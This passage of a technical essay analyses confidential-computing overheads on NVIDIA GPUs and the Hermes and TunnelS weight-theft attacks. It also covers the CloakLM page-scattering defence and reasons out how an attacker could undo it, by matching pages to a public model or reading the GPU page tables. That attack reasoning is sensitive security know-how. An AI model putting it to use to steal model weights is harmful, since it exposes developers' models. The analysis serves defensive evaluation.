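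The host also has to copy each new token back from the GPU. Normally, the GPU starts its next step while that copy is under way. In confidential mode the copy has to finish first, so the GPU sits idle. With Qwen3-8B and 64 simultaneous requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and its power use fell from 687 to 543 watts.

Software can remove most of both delays. A CUDA graph records a series of GPU operations so the host can start them all with one command. In the synthetic test, this reduced the time per step from 2.41 to 1.04 times the unprotected time. Asad and Grunseid also moved the copying of tokens to a separate worker, which let the GPU continue computing. Not all standard software includes these changes yet, so two companies with identical hardware could see very different slowdowns.

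The slowdown from encrypting links between GPUs is harder to avoid. Encryption reduced the links' bandwidth by 11% to 18% and raised the delay for a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. For a common operation in which all the GPUs add up their results, the paper reports a 10% loss, but its measurements of 185 GB/s without encryption and 156 GB/s with it imply 16%.

Sending less data between GPUs reduces the slowdown. Running MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the slowdown and still gave 94% of the throughput. GPUs exchange most data while reading the prompt, so requests with short answers slow down more than those with long ones. The slowdown also depends on how the software divides the model. With 32,000-token prompts, a model whose attention layers were split across GPUs lost 14.5%, while a different model with unsplit attention layers lost 1.9%.

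Protection also slows model loading. The link from the host carried 52 GB/s without protection and between 3.5 and 10 GB/s with it, depending on the test. At those speeds, 140 GB of weights would take 14 to 40 seconds to load instead of about 3. This delay occurs only when the model starts, unless the software keeps moving weights or conversation data in and out of the GPU.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports similar results for the newer B300, using a model with 397 billion weights. The headline figure is 98% of normal performance, but throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, and only two of the fourteen tests reached 98%. This loss is still modest for protection that covers every link to the GPU.

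### Would encrypting HBM cost too much?

Jain and colleagues say that encrypting HBM would add a prohibitive overhead to every memory access, but they give no figures. A rough estimate suggests otherwise. The HBM in a Blackwell GPU delivers 8 TB/s, which in 16-byte AES blocks is:

8 × 10¹² ÷ 16 = 5 × 10¹¹ AES blocks per second

That would take about 357 pipelined engines of the kind Naskar projected for Tessera, running at 1.4 GHz. In a 28-nanometre process, each engine would take up 0.04 square millimetres and draw 90 milliwatts, or about 0.5 picojoules per bit. Together they would take up 14 square millimetres and draw 32 watts. Asad and Grunseid measured B200s drawing between 545 and 728 watts while serving a language model, with and without confidential mode, so encryption would add 4% to 6% to the GPU's power draw.

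Rubin's HBM is much faster, at up to 22 TB/s. It would need about 980 engines, which together would occupy 39 square millimetres and draw 88 watts.

These are rough figures for an old manufacturing process, and a current one should need less area and power. The choice of engine affects the total even more than the process does. GuardNN's engines take about 0.03 square millimetres per GB/s, which would come to 240 square millimetres for a Blackwell GPU. That is a lot of chip area, so the estimate assumes large, fast engines instead of many small ones.

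Version numbers and tamper checks would add to the total. The weights could share one version number, but the key-value cache would need many more. An 8-byte tag for every 512 bytes would use 1.6% of the memory bandwidth, or about 125 GB/s.

NVIDIA already sells a GPU that encrypts its memory. Akamai's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* lists the card's memory bandwidth as 1,597 GB/s, about a fifth of the B200's. NVIDIA's release notes do not cover the overhead of encrypting that traffic or whether the card can detect altered data. But they show that encryption at 1.6 TB/s is practical, and encrypting five times as much traffic looks possible, though resource-intensive. NVIDIA's stated reason for leaving the H100's HBM unencrypted is the security of the package, not the overhead of encryption.

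### Hermes and TunnelS

Without confidential mode, weights cross the PCIe link between host and GPU as plaintext. In Hermes, a 2021 attack, an attacker with physical access to the server attaches a device to this link, without touching the server's software. The device records the data on the link and the addresses it goes to, from which the attacker can work out the network's structure and exact weights.

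The TunnelS attack copies weights that are already in GPU memory. As Jain and colleagues describe it, the attacker controls another host on the same infrastructure and uses a modified GPU driver. The attack reads the victim's GPU memory through spare capacity on the PCIe link, without running code on the victim's host or interrupting the model.

Popular software makes both attacks easier because it loads a model's layers in order and usually gives each one a continuous stretch of memory. An attacker with a raw copy of the memory can therefore find where layers begin and end without the software's records.

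Confidential mode is designed to block both routes by encrypting PCIe traffic and rejecting outside reads with firewalls. Many GPUs don't have it, though, and many operators leave it off. Jain and colleagues cite slowdowns of 10% to 20% as one reason, but the newer Blackwell results weaken that argument.

### Scattering a model across memory

CloakLM is a software defence that works without confidential mode. It depends on the host's operating system and drivers being trustworthy, and it is meant to make copying a model harder, not impossible. Jain and colleagues added it to vLLM and PyTorch in about 300 lines of code.

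When the model loads, CloakLM shuffles the order of its layers, so an observer of the PCIe link can't assume that the first weights to arrive belong to the first layer. It also fills spare PCIe capacity with dummy transfers. In GPU memory, it scatters the model's 2 MB pages across random physical locations. The GPU's page tables map these locations to contiguous stretches of virtual memory, so the program runs as before.

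| Measurement | Default software | CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, share of memory in continuous stretches | 91.41% | 2.38% |
| Qwen 3 14B, share of memory in continuous stretches | 95.57% | 1.57% |
| Time to copy 48 GB over PCIe | 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |
| Largest model rebuilt from a memory copy in about 8 hours | 11 GB | Under 64 MB |

For the last row, the simulated attacker copied the memory using the TunnelS method. The attacker knew the model's architecture and had one correct input-output pair, and tried different arrangements of the continuous pieces until the model gave the right output. With CloakLM, a 64 MB model becomes 32 separate pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

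The Hermes test was less realistic. Jain and colleagues had no PCIe recording device, so they logged the transfers in software and simulated the traffic. The target was a small two-class image classifier rather than a language model. Shuffling the layers reduced the copy's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing.

Slowing the copy to eight minutes gives little protection on its own, because an attacker who can read GPU memory undetected can probably wait that long. The extra traffic also delays loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte. Scattering the pages takes another 1.5 to 3 seconds, but Jain and colleagues found no measurable change in the time per step afterwards.

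CloakLM can scatter the pages again while the model is running, and performance stayed stable when it did this every 1,500 steps. Each scattering takes 1.6 seconds, which averages about 1 millisecond per step. The test card takes about 19 milliseconds to read an 8-billion-weight model from memory, so the overhead could reach 5% or 6% when the GPU is serving few requests.

NVIDIA sells this card, the L40S, with 48 GB of GDDR6 on separate chips outside the package, not the 46 GB of HBM that the paper reports. The software should work in the same way on HBM, but these experiments do not measure its speed there or how hard it is to read HBM physically.

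### Putting the pages back in order

CloakLM changes where the pages are but not what they contain. In the test, the attacker had to put every page in the right place to get the correct output. Comparing pages one at a time would be much easier, for the same reason that attackers can match shuffled columns of weights to a public model.

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a public model with 8 billion 16-bit weights. The model fills about 8,000 pages, and each page holds about a million weights that differ only slightly from the public ones. Comparing every stolen page with every public page takes about 64 million comparisons, which a computer could do quickly because a small sample of weights from each page should be enough to recognise a match. The attacker might also have to allow for a different number format or for weights that start at a different point within a page, but the search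 would still be far smaller than trying every possible arrangement of the pages.

A model with no public relative would be harder to rebuild, but an attacker could still look for patterns in its pages. If each row of a weight matrix has 4,096 16-bit weights, a page holds 256 complete rows. Some columns usually contain larger weights than others throughout a matrix, so pages from the same matrix would tend to share a pattern. An attacker could group the pages by that pattern, then look for the right order within each group. Jain and colleagues test neither this method nor a comparison with a public model, so it is unknown how well either would work. Scattering the pages again would not stop either method, because each page keeps its contents.

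It may be even simpler to read the GPU's page tables, which record where every page went. GPUs keep these tables in their own memory, which is how GDDRHammer was able to corrupt them, so a complete copy of that memory would probably include them. Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who can read this record, but anyone who can copy all of the memory may already have it.
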